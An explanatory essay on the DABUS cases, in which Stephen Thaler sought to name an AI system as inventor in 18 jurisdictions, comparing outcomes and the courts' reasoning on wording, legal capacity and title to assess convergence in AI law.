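# AI inventor and AI author cases around the world, and what they show about convergence in AI law

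## The applications, the legal terms and the results by country

The DABUS cases are patent applications, and the resulting litigation, in which the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler named an artificial intelligence system as the inventor. Thaler filed the first applications in 2018 with the UK and European patent offices, and over the following years he made nearly the same request in 18 jurisdictions. Most refused it. South Africa granted a patent that names the machine. An Australian judge ruled in Thaler's favor in 2021, but a larger bench of the same court reversed that ruling the following April. Courts in Germany and Switzerland rejected the machine as inventor but allowed Thaler to name himself. In a separate line of cases, Thaler and others sought copyright in machine-made works.

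A patent gives its owner the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. There is no world patent, so each country grants its own. In much of Europe, a regional body, the European Patent Office (EPO), examines applications on behalf of its member states. A count of "jurisdictions" can therefore include an office that belongs to no single country. Anyone who wants protection everywhere has to persuade many offices, under laws that different parliaments wrote.

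The cases interest people outside patent law because governments are now writing rules for the most capable AI models, and nobody knows whether those rules will converge or diverge. Many legal systems have seldom had to answer the same question about AI within a few years of one another, but they did in these cases, and their answers provide some evidence about convergence. How strong that evidence is depends first on what the offices and courts decided, which some summaries, including one from Thaler's side, get partly wrong.

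### Thaler, DABUS and the two inventions

DABUS is short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". Thaler built, owns and runs the system. The fullest public record of the cases is *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, compiled for its member states. It often uses words like "allegedly" when describing the machine, because its description comes from a book chapter by Ryan Abbott, the law professor who leads the Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the test cases.

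On that account, DABUS grew out of a pair of neural networks. The first learns from data and then disturbs its own connection weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, so that its output drifts away from its training examples. The second has a record of the training data, measures how new each output is, and turns the disturbance up or down. A larger system can link thousands of such networks, each representing a concept such as warmth. It stops when a chain of ideas ends in a concept it rates as important. Abbott maintains that nobody told DABUS to invent an emergency light. Thaler had it look for things that could prevent death, and it connected that aim with a new way of flashing a lamp.

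One of the two inventions is a lamp that pulses about four times a second in an irregular pattern with a stated fractal dimension of about one half. According to the application, this signal stands out against competing lights. The other is a food and drink container whose wall follows a fractal profile, with pits on one side that form bulges on the other. The bulges of one container fit the pits of the next, so several can lock together, and the uneven surface improves grip and lets heat pass faster.

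The litigation mostly did not examine whether the machine really did this work. The British courts, including the Supreme Court, assumed that Thaler's factual account was true, as the High Court recorded in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). The professional institute of European patent attorneys complained in 2021 that neither the specification nor anything Thaler filed afterwards explained how the machine had devised the inventions. The Seoul Administrative Court also expressed doubt in 2023, saying that no data showed an AI able to decide and act without algorithms or data from people. The cases are good evidence of how the law treats a claim that a machine invented something, but poor evidence that the claim is true.

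### Inventor, applicant and entitlement

Patent law distinguishes the inventor from the owner of the patent. The inventor is the person the law treats as having made the invention, and the right to the patent starts with that person. The applicant is the person or company that asks for the patent and would own it. The inventor and applicant are often different, as when a chemist makes a new compound and her employer applies for the patent. Once settled, the inventor stays the same even if the patent changes owners.

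Entitlement is the legal link by which the right to a patent passes from inventor to applicant, usually through a contract of assignment or a rule about inventions that employees make. A person who acquires the right this way is the inventor's "successor in title". In most systems, an applicant who is not the inventor must explain how they acquired the right, alongside the designation of inventor, which is the statement in the application identifying the inventor.

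Thaler sought to name DABUS as the inventor and himself as the applicant. He did not ask for the machine to own anything, and the project has always accepted that DABUS has no rights. A machine lacks legal capacity, the ability to hold and transfer rights, so it cannot sign an assignment or become an employee. To claim the inventions, Thaler therefore relied on accession, the property rule that the owner of a thing owns what it produces. The project argued that Thaler owned whatever his machine invented, just as a farmer owns the calves of his cows. It also argued that patents on machine-made inventions would reward people for building inventive machines and for publishing results they might otherwise keep secret. It added that a person who takes credit for a machine's work wrongs the human inventors who did their own.

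Patent offices check the designation of inventor during formal examination, when they confirm that the papers are complete and in order. In substantive examination, they check that the invention is new, not obvious to a specialist (the "inventive step") and otherwise patentable. The check on the designation is often light. According to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/35/7)* (2025), many jurisdictions check only that someone is named. The German Patent Act states that the patent office does not verify the accuracy of the designation. Almost everywhere, the dispute therefore concerned one entry on a form, and most offices stopped there without examining whether the container or the lamp deserved a patent.

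### From the first filings to 18 jurisdictions

Thaler deliberately chose the British office for his first filings. He filed one application for each invention there, on 17 October and 7 November 2018, and filed the same pair at the EPO. Neither office required him to name an inventor on the day of filing. The British office could also give a preliminary opinion on the substance before it dealt with formalities. According to the project, it found both inventions new, inventive and useful, a finding that would ordinarily lead to a patent.

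Thaler named DABUS as the inventor only after the applications had received a favorable opinion. The order mattered to the strategy because the offices could then hardly refuse the applications over the quality of the inventions and would have to refuse them over the inventor. The project describes the disclosure as a matter of candor and points out that a false statement about inventorship can bring criminal penalties in the United States and Canada. When the EPO invited Thaler to designate an inventor, he named DABUS again, describing himself first as the machine's employer and later as its successor in title. The EPO refused both applications in November 2019, and the British office refused the two filed there on 4 December.

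On 17 September 2019 Thaler filed a single international application for the container and the lamp under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT). The PCT allows an applicant to file one document that counts as a filing in many countries, but it does not lead to an international patent. After an international phase, the application enters a "national phase" in each chosen country, where the local office decides under local law. In the space for the inventor Thaler wrote "DABUS, The Invention was autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence", and an accompanying declaration gave a street address in Missouri for the machine. WIPO, which administers the treaty, processed the application normally. It did not have to decide whether a machine could be named as the inventor, because under the treaty even a missing inventor's name has no consequence in a country whose law allows the applicant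 to supply it later.

According to the project, the applications in all 18 jurisdictions came from this one document, the PCT application. WIPO's dates do not quite fit that account. The British and European filings came first, and two Israeli applications of 8 August 2019 already relied on them and on an American one, so four of the 18 routes were open before the PCT application existed. The German case that later reached the country's highest civil court also began with a national filing. Japan, Australia, New Zealand and others did receive the PCT text, between 2020 and 2022. The inventions and the named inventor were the same throughout, but the papers filed and the stage at which officials had to look at the inventor's name differed.

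### What the treaties fix and what they leave open

If a treaty defined the word "inventor", agreement among its members would be unremarkable. None of the main patent treaties does.

The oldest of the treaties, the Paris Convention of 1883, comes closest to the subject in Article 4ter, which gives the inventor "the right to be mentioned as such in the patent". States added the article at a conference in London in 1934. The idea came from a committee of the International Labour Organization that wanted protection for employees who invent, including fair pay. The delegates left out pay because they could not agree on it, but they adopted the right to credit without opposition. The right does not affect ownership or money, and the inventor may waive it unless national law forbids that. The convention lets each country decide who counts as an inventor.

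The TRIPS Agreement, the intellectual property treaty of the World Trade Organization, has no inventorship provision of its own. It incorporates Article 4ter of the Paris Convention by reference, which binds WTO members that never joined that convention. Under the PCT's instructions for filling in forms, an application must give the inventor's name where national law requires it at filing, and the names of natural persons, the legal term for human beings, must be written family name first. A fourth treaty, the Patent Law Treaty, in principle bars its members from imposing formal requirements beyond those of the PCT. A lawyer can argue that rules about family names imply a human inventor, but they do not explicitly require one.

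The European Patent Convention, under which the EPO works, is more detailed. Article 60(1) gives the right to a patent to the inventor or the inventor's successor in title. Article 81 requires every application to designate the inventor and, where someone else applies, to state the origin of the right. An implementing rule requires the inventor's family name, given names, country and place of residence. The Convention does not define "inventor" either, so in its 2021 decision the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal relied on the word's ordinary meaning and the purpose of the surrounding articles.

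National statutes treat the term "inventor" differently. In 2021 the law firm Baker McKenzie compared three of them. The American act defines the inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, the British act uses "actual deviser", and the Australian act does not define the term. Israel does not require an applicant to name an inventor. According to the project, Austria doesn't either, and Cyprus and Monaco have reported that they accept companies as inventors. The many offices that refused the applications did so without a definition that their governments had all signed.

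### Three kinds of convergence

The DABUS record looks more uniform under some meanings of "the countries agreed" than under others.

Convergence of outcome means that different legal systems reach the same result. For example, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in 2022, and the Indian Patent Office did the same in 2026.

Convergence of reasoning is stricter, because it requires legal systems to reach the same result on the same grounds. The American and Indian decisions do not converge in this sense, since the American judges relied on the word "individual" in their statute, while the Indian official relied on the machine's lack of legal capacity. The Indian and EPO decisions do, because the EPO's board had also reasoned that an inventor must be able to hold rights.

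Convergence of application means that different legal systems treat the same facts and documents alike when they apply a shared rule. Germany and the EPO share the rule that only a human can be the designated inventor. In November 2021 the German Federal Patent Court accepted a designation that named Thaler as the person "who caused the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention". Thaler later submitted almost the same sentence, in German, to the EPO, and a board of appeal rejected it in February 2026. Counting refusals does not measure this kind of agreement, which matters most to an applicant who wants to file the same papers worldwide.

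### The results in 18 jurisdictions

The table gives the latest decision on whether DABUS could be the inventor, then the result of any fallback, which was either an auxiliary request or a divisional application. An auxiliary request is a substitute version of an application that the office or court considers only if it refuses the preferred version. A divisional application is split off from an earlier application and keeps its filing date. "None reported" means that neither WIPO nor the project records a fallback. WIPO's compilation covers every jurisdiction except Taiwan. The project is the only source for Taiwan, and it gives no date.

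| Jurisdiction | Date | Deciding body | Machine as inventor | Fallback | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 13 April 2022 | Full Federal Court | Refused, reversing a 2021 ruling | None reported | Final; High Court declined to hear an appeal |
| Brazil | August 2022 | Legal office of the patent office (opinion) | Refused | None reported | Under appeal at last report (March 2026) |
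| Canada | 5 June 2025 | Commissioner of Patents | Refused | None reported | Appeal before the Federal Court |
| China | January 2024 | Patent office review panel | Refused | None reported | Case before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court |
| European Patent Office | 21 December 2021 | Legal Board of Appeal | Refused | Refused, 5 February 2026 | Final |
| Germany | 11 June 2024 | Federal Court of Justice | Refused | Thaler accepted | Back at the patent office for examination |
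| India | 15 April 2026 | Patent Office | Refused | None reported | Appeal before the Delhi High Court |
| Israel | 31 December 2025 | Tel Aviv-Jaffa District Court | Refused | None reported | Final |
| Japan | 30 January 2025 | Intellectual Property High Court | Refused | None reported | Final; Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in March 2026 |
| New Zealand | 17 March 2023 | High Court | Refused | None reported | Court of Appeal hearing set for February 2026; outcome unconfirmed |
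| Saudi Arabia | 1 January 2024 | Saudi Authority for Intellectual Property | Refused | None reported | Final |
| Singapore | No decision | Patent office | No ruling; formal examination cleared in October 2022 | None reported | Abandoned, 22 September 2023 |
| South Africa | July 2021 | Patent office | Accepted, without substantive examination | Not needed | Patent granted |
| South Korea | 16 May 2024 | Seoul High Court | Refused | None reported | Under appeal at last report (March 2026) |
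| Switzerland | 26 June 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Refused | No inventor: refused. Thaler: accepted | Back at the patent office for examination |
| Taiwan | Not reported | Not reported | Refused | None reported | Final |
| United Kingdom | 20 December 2023 | Supreme Court | Refused | Thaler refused, 1 September 2025 | Final; Court of Appeal declined to hear an appeal |
| United States | 5 August 2022 | Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | Refused | None reported | Final; Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal |

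People often take their tally of these cases from the project. Its page of 6 March 2026 lists three successes (South Africa, Germany and Switzerland), five refusals under appeal, eight final refusals and two pending applications (India and Singapore). Several of these entries need correcting.

The Indian office refused the application on 15 April 2026. It had issued an examination report in October 2021 and held a hearing in November 2024, so the project was mistaken in March when it described the application as awaiting a first examination. The Singapore application was no longer pending in March, having lapsed into abandonment two and a half years earlier without any ruling on the inventor.

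The German and Swiss entries are successes only for Thaler's attempt to get a patent. Both courts rejected the claim that a machine can be an inventor. The summary of the German judgment that Germany sent to WIPO opens with the rule that only a natural person can be designated as inventor. Each court accepted Thaler as the inventor and returned the application for examination, which it may still fail. The only right he holds in either country is a German utility model from 2022, which lasts for less time than a patent and which the office registers without substantive examination.

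With those corrections, South Africa is the only one of the 18 jurisdictions where a granted patent names DABUS as the inventor. Sixteen have refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, and Singapore never decided. Eight of the refusals are final and left Thaler with nothing, while two allowed him to be named as the inventor instead. In the other six, an appeal is open or its outcome is unconfirmed. Even if Thaler won all six, ten of the 18 jurisdictions would still have refused DABUS.

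In two of the eight final refusals, Thaler also tried and failed to have himself named as inventor instead of the machine. In Britain he lost before the High Court in September 2025, and Vioque (2025), in *Thaler Loses Appeal In AI-Patent Inventor Case*, reported a further defeat on 21 November, which is consistent with the Court of Appeal's refusal to hear him. At the EPO he filed a main request and four auxiliary requests. The board rejected the main request and the first three auxiliary requests. It declined to consider the fourth, which named Thaler without mentioning DABUS, because he had filed it too late, so no board has ruled on this simplest version.

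Among the open cases, India's has moved most recently. The patent office refused the application on two independent grounds, the inventor and the lack of an inventive step. Thaler appealed to the Delhi High Court, but winning on the first ground alone would not get him a patent. The finding that the claims were obvious is also hard to reconcile with the favorable preliminary opinion from Britain. Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position* (2026) reports that on 30 July the court gave the patent office six weeks to reply and listed the case for 18 September, without having considered the merits. No later ruling has been found.

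In Canada, Thaler filed his notice of appeal on 5 December 2025. He wants the Federal Court to declare DABUS an inventor itself, rather than send the matter back to the Commissioner, which is the more usual request. Sanft (2025), in *DABUS Down, Not Done*, thinks the court is unlikely to grant everything he asks for. Bennett Jones' *Appeal Filed Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI* said the hearing would likely take place in the second half of 2026, before a single judge whose decision either side could appeal to a panel of three. No judgment has been found so far.

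New Zealand's result is the hardest to determine. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2023), the High Court upheld the patent office's decision. RNZ's *Can artificial intelligence legally be an inventor?* reports that Thaler obtained leave to appeal and that the Court of Appeal set a hearing for 24 February 2026. Ten days after that date, the project still listed the appeal as pending.

According to ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*, Thaler's challenge in China is still before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, but the article relies on the project's own tracker for this. China's examination guidelines now expressly exclude AI systems as inventors, which narrows his prospects. In South Korea, the latest known judgment is the Seoul High Court's *Appeal for revocation against invalidation of a patent application* (2024), which dismissed his appeal and ordered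 him to pay the costs. Only the project reports that the Korean and Brazilian refusals are under appeal, and its mistakes about India and Singapore are a reason to treat its Korean and Brazilian entries as uncertain.

Brazil might also change its position on AI inventors through legislation. A 2024 bill would let an applicant seek a patent in the name of an AI system and would treat that system as the inventor. The rapporteur of the congressional committee on science and technology proposed a substitute text. Brazil had enacted neither version by November 2025, when WIPO described the bill to its members.

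## Why courts refused to name a machine as inventor

Thaler's applications failed because his account of what DABUS did, even if true, did not identify anyone the law could treat as an inventor. In the European Patent Office's *Designation of inventor/DABUS II* (2021), the Legal Board of Appeal explained that an office can refuse an application without checking who made the invention or whether an assignment took place. The office must check that the applicant's statement, taken as true, names an inventor within the meaning of the European Patent Convention and gives a source the Convention allows for the applicant's right to the patent. The decision, J 9/20, concerned the lamp and is almost identical to J 8/20, which the board issued on the container the same day.

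British judges reasoned similarly. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court said the patent office had nothing to investigate. The only question was whether the facts Thaler asserted, taken as true, gave him a right to a patent. In the court below, one of the three judges would have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated what he believed, but the other two disagreed.

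Courts refused on three grounds: the wording of the statutes, the inventor's capacity to hold a right, and how Thaler claimed to have acquired that right. Any one of these is enough to defeat an application that names only a machine, so judges could choose whichever suited their statute. Many used more than one.

### The wording of the statutes

The American refusal rests almost entirely on the word "individual." Since 2011 the US Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, or the individuals who did so together. The Supreme Court held in 2012, in a case about a different statute, that "individual" means a human being unless Congress indicated otherwise. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit found no such indication in the Patent Act and concluded that DABUS, which is not a human being, cannot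 be an inventor.

The rest of the Act supported this reading. Its drafters referred to an inventor as "himself or herself", never as "itself", and required each inventor to declare a belief that he or she is the original inventor. Thaler had submitted that declaration on DABUS's behalf. The judges did not decide whether a machine can hold beliefs, but they found nothing in the record showing that one can.

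Thaler relied on a provision that allows "whoever" invents something new and useful to obtain a patent. He pointed out that American statutes use "whoever" for companies as well as people. The judges answered that the same provision makes patents subject to the Act's other requirements, including its definition of an inventor. Thaler also cited a rule that how an invention was made does not affect whether it can be patented. The judges held that this rule concerns obviousness, protecting inventions that result from routine testing, and does not affect who can be an inventor.

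Britain's Patents Act of 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. "Deviser" is less clearly limited to humans than "individual" is, because, as Thaler's lawyer later argued in New Zealand, a noun of this kind can refer to a person or a thing, as "printer" can. Lord Kitchin, writing for all five justices of the UK Supreme Court, gave the word what he took to be its ordinary meaning, a person who devises something new. He relied heavily on the surrounding provisions, which require an applicant to identify the "person or persons" he believes to be the inventor. They also allow a patent to go only to the inventor, to someone with a prior claim to the invention, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". The House of Lords had also held in 2007 that the inventor is the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. Lord Kitchin concluded that the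 Act permits only one interpretation, that an inventor must be a natural person.

Justice Palmer of the High Court of New Zealand was much less certain about the phrase "actual deviser". New Zealand's Patents Act of 2013 also defines the inventor this way, but it dropped some of the references to a "person" in the country's earlier law. Thaler's lawyer argued that AI already existed in 2013 and that Parliament had made the definition independent of whether the deviser was human. Justice Palmer accepted that the text was wide enough to include a machine. He found the other provisions "strictly ambivalent", though they leaned toward a human inventor, and thought even the Act's purpose could be argued both ways.

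The judge found the legislative history decisive, which he described as unusual. Legislators had assumed a human inventor in every New Zealand patent statute from 1860 onward. Under the old concept of a "true and first inventor", someone who only brought an invention into the country could qualify, and officials proposed the new definition of inventor to stop that. Nothing suggested that Parliament had machines in mind. The assistant commissioner who first refused the application had remarked that no other creature on earth seemed ever to have made a patentable invention and that the office had received no disclosures "from other worlds".

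The argument from wording is strong in the United States and weaker elsewhere. A court whose statute contains "individual" can rely on that word alone, but the New Zealand judgment shows that "actual deviser" has to be read alongside other provisions or the history. A legislature could also easily remove the argument by changing the wording.

Thaler replied that judges should read the words in light of what patents are for, which includes encouraging people to build inventive machines and disclose the results. The Artificial Inventor Project also argues on its *Patent* page that refusal would discourage people from bringing the inventions to market. It gives the example of medicines, where most of the cost is in clinical testing rather than in finding the drug. A company that could not patent a drug because a machine had found it might never pay for the trials.

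The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit dismissed these arguments as speculative and said they had no basis in the Act or the record. Justice Palmer accepted that patents might encourage investment in inventive AI, but he could not see that naming the machine as inventor made any difference. Whether the owner can get a patent at all might matter, but nobody had established in the case before him that refusing one would reduce innovation.

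In Europe, Thaler also argued that the public has a right to know how an invention came about. The EPO's board found no such right in the Convention. Inventors can ask the office to leave their names off the published patent, and applicants who want to credit a machine can explain its role in the description of the invention.

The disclosure argument identifies a possible gap. The board agreed with Thaler that the Convention does not limit patentable inventions to those made by people, and conceded that there could therefore be inventions that qualify for a patent but to which nobody has a right. This gives people a reason for secrecy only if neither the owner nor the user of the machine can lawfully be named instead. If one of them can, refusing to name the machine only prevents the owner from having it recognised as the inventor. The argument has some force as policy, but it could not change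 the meaning of "individual", and in New Zealand it lacked evidence.

### The inventor as the first holder of the right

Many patent laws do not use a word like "individual" that would help limit inventors to humans. Courts in those systems looked instead at the legal effect of being an inventor. The right to a patent starts with the inventor, and only someone with legal capacity can hold a right. A machine has no legal capacity, as Thaler himself accepted, so it cannot be an inventor.

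The European Patent Office's board took this approach in 2021. It said that Article 60(1) of the Convention gives the right to the inventor, which presupposes a person able to hold it. It found that two English dictionaries define "inventor" as a person who invents, and saw no sign that the Convention used the word in a special sense. It also reasoned that naming a machine would serve none of the main purposes of designating an inventor, which are to protect the inventor's rights, to help inventors claim any compensation due under national law, and to identify the legal basis of the application.

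Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave the clearest account of why coming up with an invention is not enough to make a machine its inventor. Thaler had argued before the EPO that inventorship is a matter of fact, and that whatever comes up with the inventive concept is the inventor. In *DABUS* (2024), the German court agreed that becoming an inventor involves a factual event, the discovery of a new technical solution, but reasoned that it also creates legal relationships. The inventor gains the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition, which German law treats as part of the inventor's personality. A machine cannot enter into these relationships, even if it could conceivably make the discovery.

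Until 1936, German law gave the right to a patent to the applicant rather than the inventor, and the courts had developed special rules for inventions that arose within a business. Those rules lost their basis when the legislature gave the right to the inventor instead. Most patent systems now also start with a human inventor, but this is a legislative choice and could be changed again.

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) set out the argument in the most detail. It reasoned that the right to a patent exists only because the Patent Act creates it, so anyone who claims the right must find a provision that grants it. The Act grants it to a person who invents something. The only exception lets an employer hold the right to an employee's invention from the moment it arises, and the court read "employee" as a human being. The Act's naming rules also imply a human inventor. An applicant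 can be identified by a *shimei*, the full name of a natural person, or a *meishō*, the name of a legal entity, but an inventor must be identified by a *shimei*.

Thaler objected that the Act does not exclude machine inventions. The judges answered that a right created by statute cannot arise just because the statute does not rule it out. They did not need to decide whether a machine's output can be an "invention", since nobody could hold the right to it either way. According to WIPO, the Tokyo District Court had relied partly on another statute, Japan's Intellectual Property Basic Act, which gives inventions as an example of things that people produce through creative activity.

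India's patent office reached the same conclusion from its rules on who may apply. The applicant must be the "true and first inventor", that person's assignee, or a deceased inventor's legal representative. In *Food Container and Devices and Methods for Attracting Enhanced Attention*, the official reasoned that an inventor must therefore be able to hold rights, assign them and be represented after death. Thaler pointed out that the Patents Act's definition of "person" includes the Government, which is not human. The official replied that the Government can own property, sue and be sued, and that Parliament had named it expressly.

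Thaler's best-known reply to the capacity argument was that companies own most patents. Since the inventor and the owner are usually different, he argued, it should not matter that a machine inventor cannot own anything.

The reply is partly right. It shows that naming DABUS as inventor would not have made DABUS an owner. It also weakens the claim that the right always starts with the inventor. Under the Japanese rule on employees, the right can belong to the employer from the outset. The British Act likewise provides for people who were already entitled to the invention when it was made. In both cases the inventor may never hold the right.

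But these routes all begin with a human inventor. The employer takes the right because an employee made the invention, and Lord Kitchin read "the invention" in the British provision as something devised by a person. Companies are also poor evidence that a non-human can invent, because every patent they own still needs a human inventor. The Federal Circuit ruled out companies and sovereign states as inventors in earlier cases, and Deeth Williams Wall's *AI Cannot Be an “Inventor” According to Commissioner of Patents* reports that Canada's commissioner excluded companies along with AI systems.

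The position of companies also shows that legal capacity cannot be the whole test, since companies have it. The EPO's board required only "a person with legal capacity", which does not clearly exclude a company. That may matter because, according to Thaler's project, two countries in the EPO's system, Cyprus and Monaco, accept companies as inventors. If a legislature ever gave AI systems legal personality, the board's formula would be difficult to use to exclude them. The American definition would still exclude them unless Congress changed it, and so would the German and Japanese requirement that an inventor be a natural person.

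### Title through ownership of the machine

Even if a court had accepted DABUS as an inventor, Thaler would still have needed to show how he acquired the right to the patent. DABUS could not assign it to him, so he needed a legal rule that gives the owner of a machine the rights to its inventions.

Thaler tried several ways to establish a right to DABUS's inventions. In the United States, he filed a document that purported to assign DABUS's rights to himself. In New Zealand, he relied on accession, first possession and "possessory title". His agent told the Indian patent office that the machine could execute a proof of right if one was needed. The Canadian office suggested that he might describe himself as DABUS's legal representative, according to Mondaq's *Robots Rejected Canada Denies AI as Patent Inventor*, but doing so did not help him.

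In a fallback request at the EPO, Thaler named no inventor and claimed the right to the patent as the owner and creator of DABUS. The board was willing to accept that the duty to designate an inventor might not apply where no human had made the invention. But it held that an applicant who is not the inventor must state the origin of the right, however the invention came about. Thaler could not be a successor in title because DABUS had never held a right to pass to him, so the request failed on title alone.

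Thaler's main argument for title was accession, the rule by which a farmer owns his cows' calves. He argued that the inventions were the expected product of a machine he had designed to invent, and that he was the first person to possess them. The British Act allows a patent to go to someone entitled to the invention under a "rule of law", and he argued that accession was such a rule.

The UK Supreme Court rejected the accession argument for two reasons. First, the Act covers only inventions that a person devised, so there was no invention to which a rule of law could apply. Second, Lord Kitchin held that accession deals with new tangible property that comes from existing tangible property, such as a calf born to a cow. DABUS had produced ideas for a container and a lamp, along with descriptions of how to make them, and he saw no principled basis for extending the doctrine to ideas.

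Lord Kitchin did not explain at length why tangibility should matter. Thaler's project offers two counterexamples: people own the bitcoin their computers mine and the goodwill their businesses build up, though neither is tangible. He did not discuss these cases. They suggest that an owner can sometimes claim an intangible product, so the reply has some force against a rule limited to physical things.

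The argument is weaker against the point that patents exist only by statute. A calf exists regardless of the law, and somebody has to own it, but any number of people can use an idea at once, and nobody has an exclusive right to it until a patent statute provides one. The Japanese judges emphasized this point. Thaler had relied on Civil Code provisions that let an owner or possessor keep the "fruits" of a thing. The Intellectual Property High Court answered that an AI is not a tangible object, so nobody can own it in the Code's sense. More importantly, the Code's fruits are products of using a thing, or money paid for its use, and a right to seek a patent is neither. General property law could not create a right that the Patent Act did not recognize.

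The accession argument therefore fails mainly because patent statutes specify who may receive a patent. The tangible property rule is the less convincing part of the British answer. An Australian trial judge accepted that Thaler could take title through the machine, but a larger bench reversed him. The New Zealand court left the question undecided because it had already rejected DABUS as the inventor.

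### Which argument decided each case

The nine decisions below can be sorted by the main ground for each refusal. The sorting is approximate because the grounds can overlap. The British judges, for example, used the rules on entitlement to interpret the word "deviser".

| Decision | Statutory words | Main ground against DABUS | Other grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | "the individual" | Wording | None |
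| United Kingdom, 2023 | "actual deviser" | Wording, read with the rules on entitlement | No title through ownership |
| New Zealand, 2023 | "actual deviser" | Wording, settled by legislative history | None; title left undecided |
| South Korea, 2023, upheld 2024 | "person" who makes an invention | Wording | Doubt that AI invents without human help |
| Canada, 2025 | "inventor" | Wording | No assignment from a valid inventor |
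| European Patent Office, 2021 | "the inventor or his successor in title" | Legal capacity | No title through ownership |
| Germany, 2024 | The inventor or legal successor | Legal capacity | None |
| Japan, 2025 | "person" that invents | Legal capacity | No title through the Civil Code |
| India, 2026 | "true and first inventor" | Legal capacity | No proof of right; no inventive step |

South Korea's patent office asked Thaler to replace DABUS with a natural person and nullified the application when he did not. Managing IP's *Can AI be named as an inventor in Korea?* reports that the Seoul Administrative Court relied on Article 33(1) of the Patent Act, which gives the right to a patent to a "person" who creates an invention or to that person's successor, and took "person" to mean a human being. According to WIPS Corp's *KIPO vs DABUS outcome of 2nd trial* (2024), the court also found that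 humans had contributed significantly to the inventions in the application. This would make South Korea unusual, because most courts accepted for the sake of argument that DABUS had worked alone. Such a finding would defeat Thaler's designation of DABUS on the facts, even under a law that allowed machine inventors. According to the Asian Patent Attorneys Association's newsletter (APAA, 2024), the Seoul High Court later reaffirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor.

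In *Thaler, Stephen L. (Re)* (2025), Canada's Commissioner of Patents refused Thaler's application on the recommendation of the Patent Appeal Board. The board considered whether "inventor" could include an AI system, whether the application could go ahead without a human inventor, and whether the constitution, policy or a treaty required Canada to recognize an AI inventor. It answered no to each question. Sookman (2025) quotes the central conclusion, that "inventor" in the Act and the rules covers only natural persons. Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be an Inventor* explains that the office also found Thaler was not entitled to apply, because he had no assignment from a valid inventor. The article adds that the decision is not binding law, though Canadian examiners will probably follow it.

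Novelty and obviousness played a part in the Indian refusal but not, according to Bennett Jones, in the Canadian one. Thaler had cut his claims in India from twenty to nine, all of which concerned the container. The Indian Patent Office compared them with three earlier documents. The closest described cylindrical containers with curved surfaces that fit together, another described containers with flanges and threads, and the third described a can with small projections on its inner coating. The official concluded that a packaging engineer would have regarded a new pattern of pits and bulges as a routine change of shape. Calling the pattern "fractal" did not make it inventive, because Thaler had supplied no data showing that it worked better than existing designs. The flexible wall did not help either, since makers of plastic and thin metal containers already used flexibility.

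Thaler had planned for the favorable British opinion to limit the Indian dispute to the question of the inventor, but the Indian office also refused the application on a second ground. The Indian official was looking at amended claims, which may partly explain why the two offices differed. The second ground also makes the Indian refusal a less clear test of machine inventorship than the American or German one.

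The nine laws describe the inventor differently, but none of the decisions accepted a machine as one. Britain and New Zealand define the inventor in the same way. New Zealand had removed some of the other wording that the British judges relied on, and its court still refused, which suggests that the result did not depend on any particular word. A better explanation is that under all of these laws, the right begins with an inventor and other people acquire it through that inventor. A machine does not fit at the start of that chain, however the statute describes the inventor.

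These decisions converge strongly on outcome but only partly on reasoning. The American judges relied on the word "individual" and never needed the argument about legal capacity, while the German judges had no such word to rely on. The difference could matter later, because an amendment that removed the American obstacle would not remove the German one. A law giving machines legal capacity might remove the German obstacle but leave the American one.

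### Requests that the courts update the law

Thaler repeatedly argued that the people who drafted patent laws had not imagined machines that invent, and that judges should not treat the laws' silence as a prohibition. The argument is reasonable in principle, since courts apply old statutes to new technology. New Zealand has a general rule that legislation applies to circumstances as they arise. In 2020 its Supreme Court relied on the text, purpose and history of the Copyright Act to hold that an "object" could include a digital file.

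Justice Palmer knew of that ruling but still refused to extend "inventor" to machines, saying that step was more appropriate for Parliament. Once a court accepts that a digital file is an object, it can apply the existing copyright rules. But a court that accepted a machine as an inventor would still have to work out who should receive the patent, because the existing rules determine this only for human inventors.

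The UK Supreme Court took the same view of its role. Lord Kitchin said that whether machine-made advances should be patentable was a policy question outside the scope of the appeal. He adopted a statement by Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing in the court below that the 1977 Act "will have to be amended" if patents are to cover such advances. The British government had already consulted on the idea and announced in June 2022 that it planned no change for the time being, because most respondents thought AI was not yet advanced enough to invent without human intervention. It promised to keep the law under review.

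The EPO's board also left the matter to lawmakers. A treaty can acquire a new meaning through its members' later practice or agreement, but the board had seen no evidence of either. It added that several solutions were conceivable and that it was not its job to choose one. It also doubted that the problem was urgent, because in 2021 it knew of no unrelated application that had raised the issue and no case law that prevented the user or owner of a machine from naming himself as inventor.

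Japan's judges said the most about what a legislature would have to decide. The Intellectual Property High Court observed that a patent is "not a heaven-sent natural right" but a tool of industrial policy. A patent lasts twenty years from filing and lets its owner stop others from using the invention, and lawmakers might not want to give machine-made inventions the same protection. The judges cited a warning in a 2016 government report that AI could generate far more material than people can. If the law protected all of it, those who own or control the machines might monopolize ideas before anyone else could think of them. This concern counters the claim that more patents always mean more innovation, though it was a prediction and not a finding. Yabe (2025), in *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, notes that Japan's Cabinet Office published its intellectual property program for 2025 after the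 judgment.

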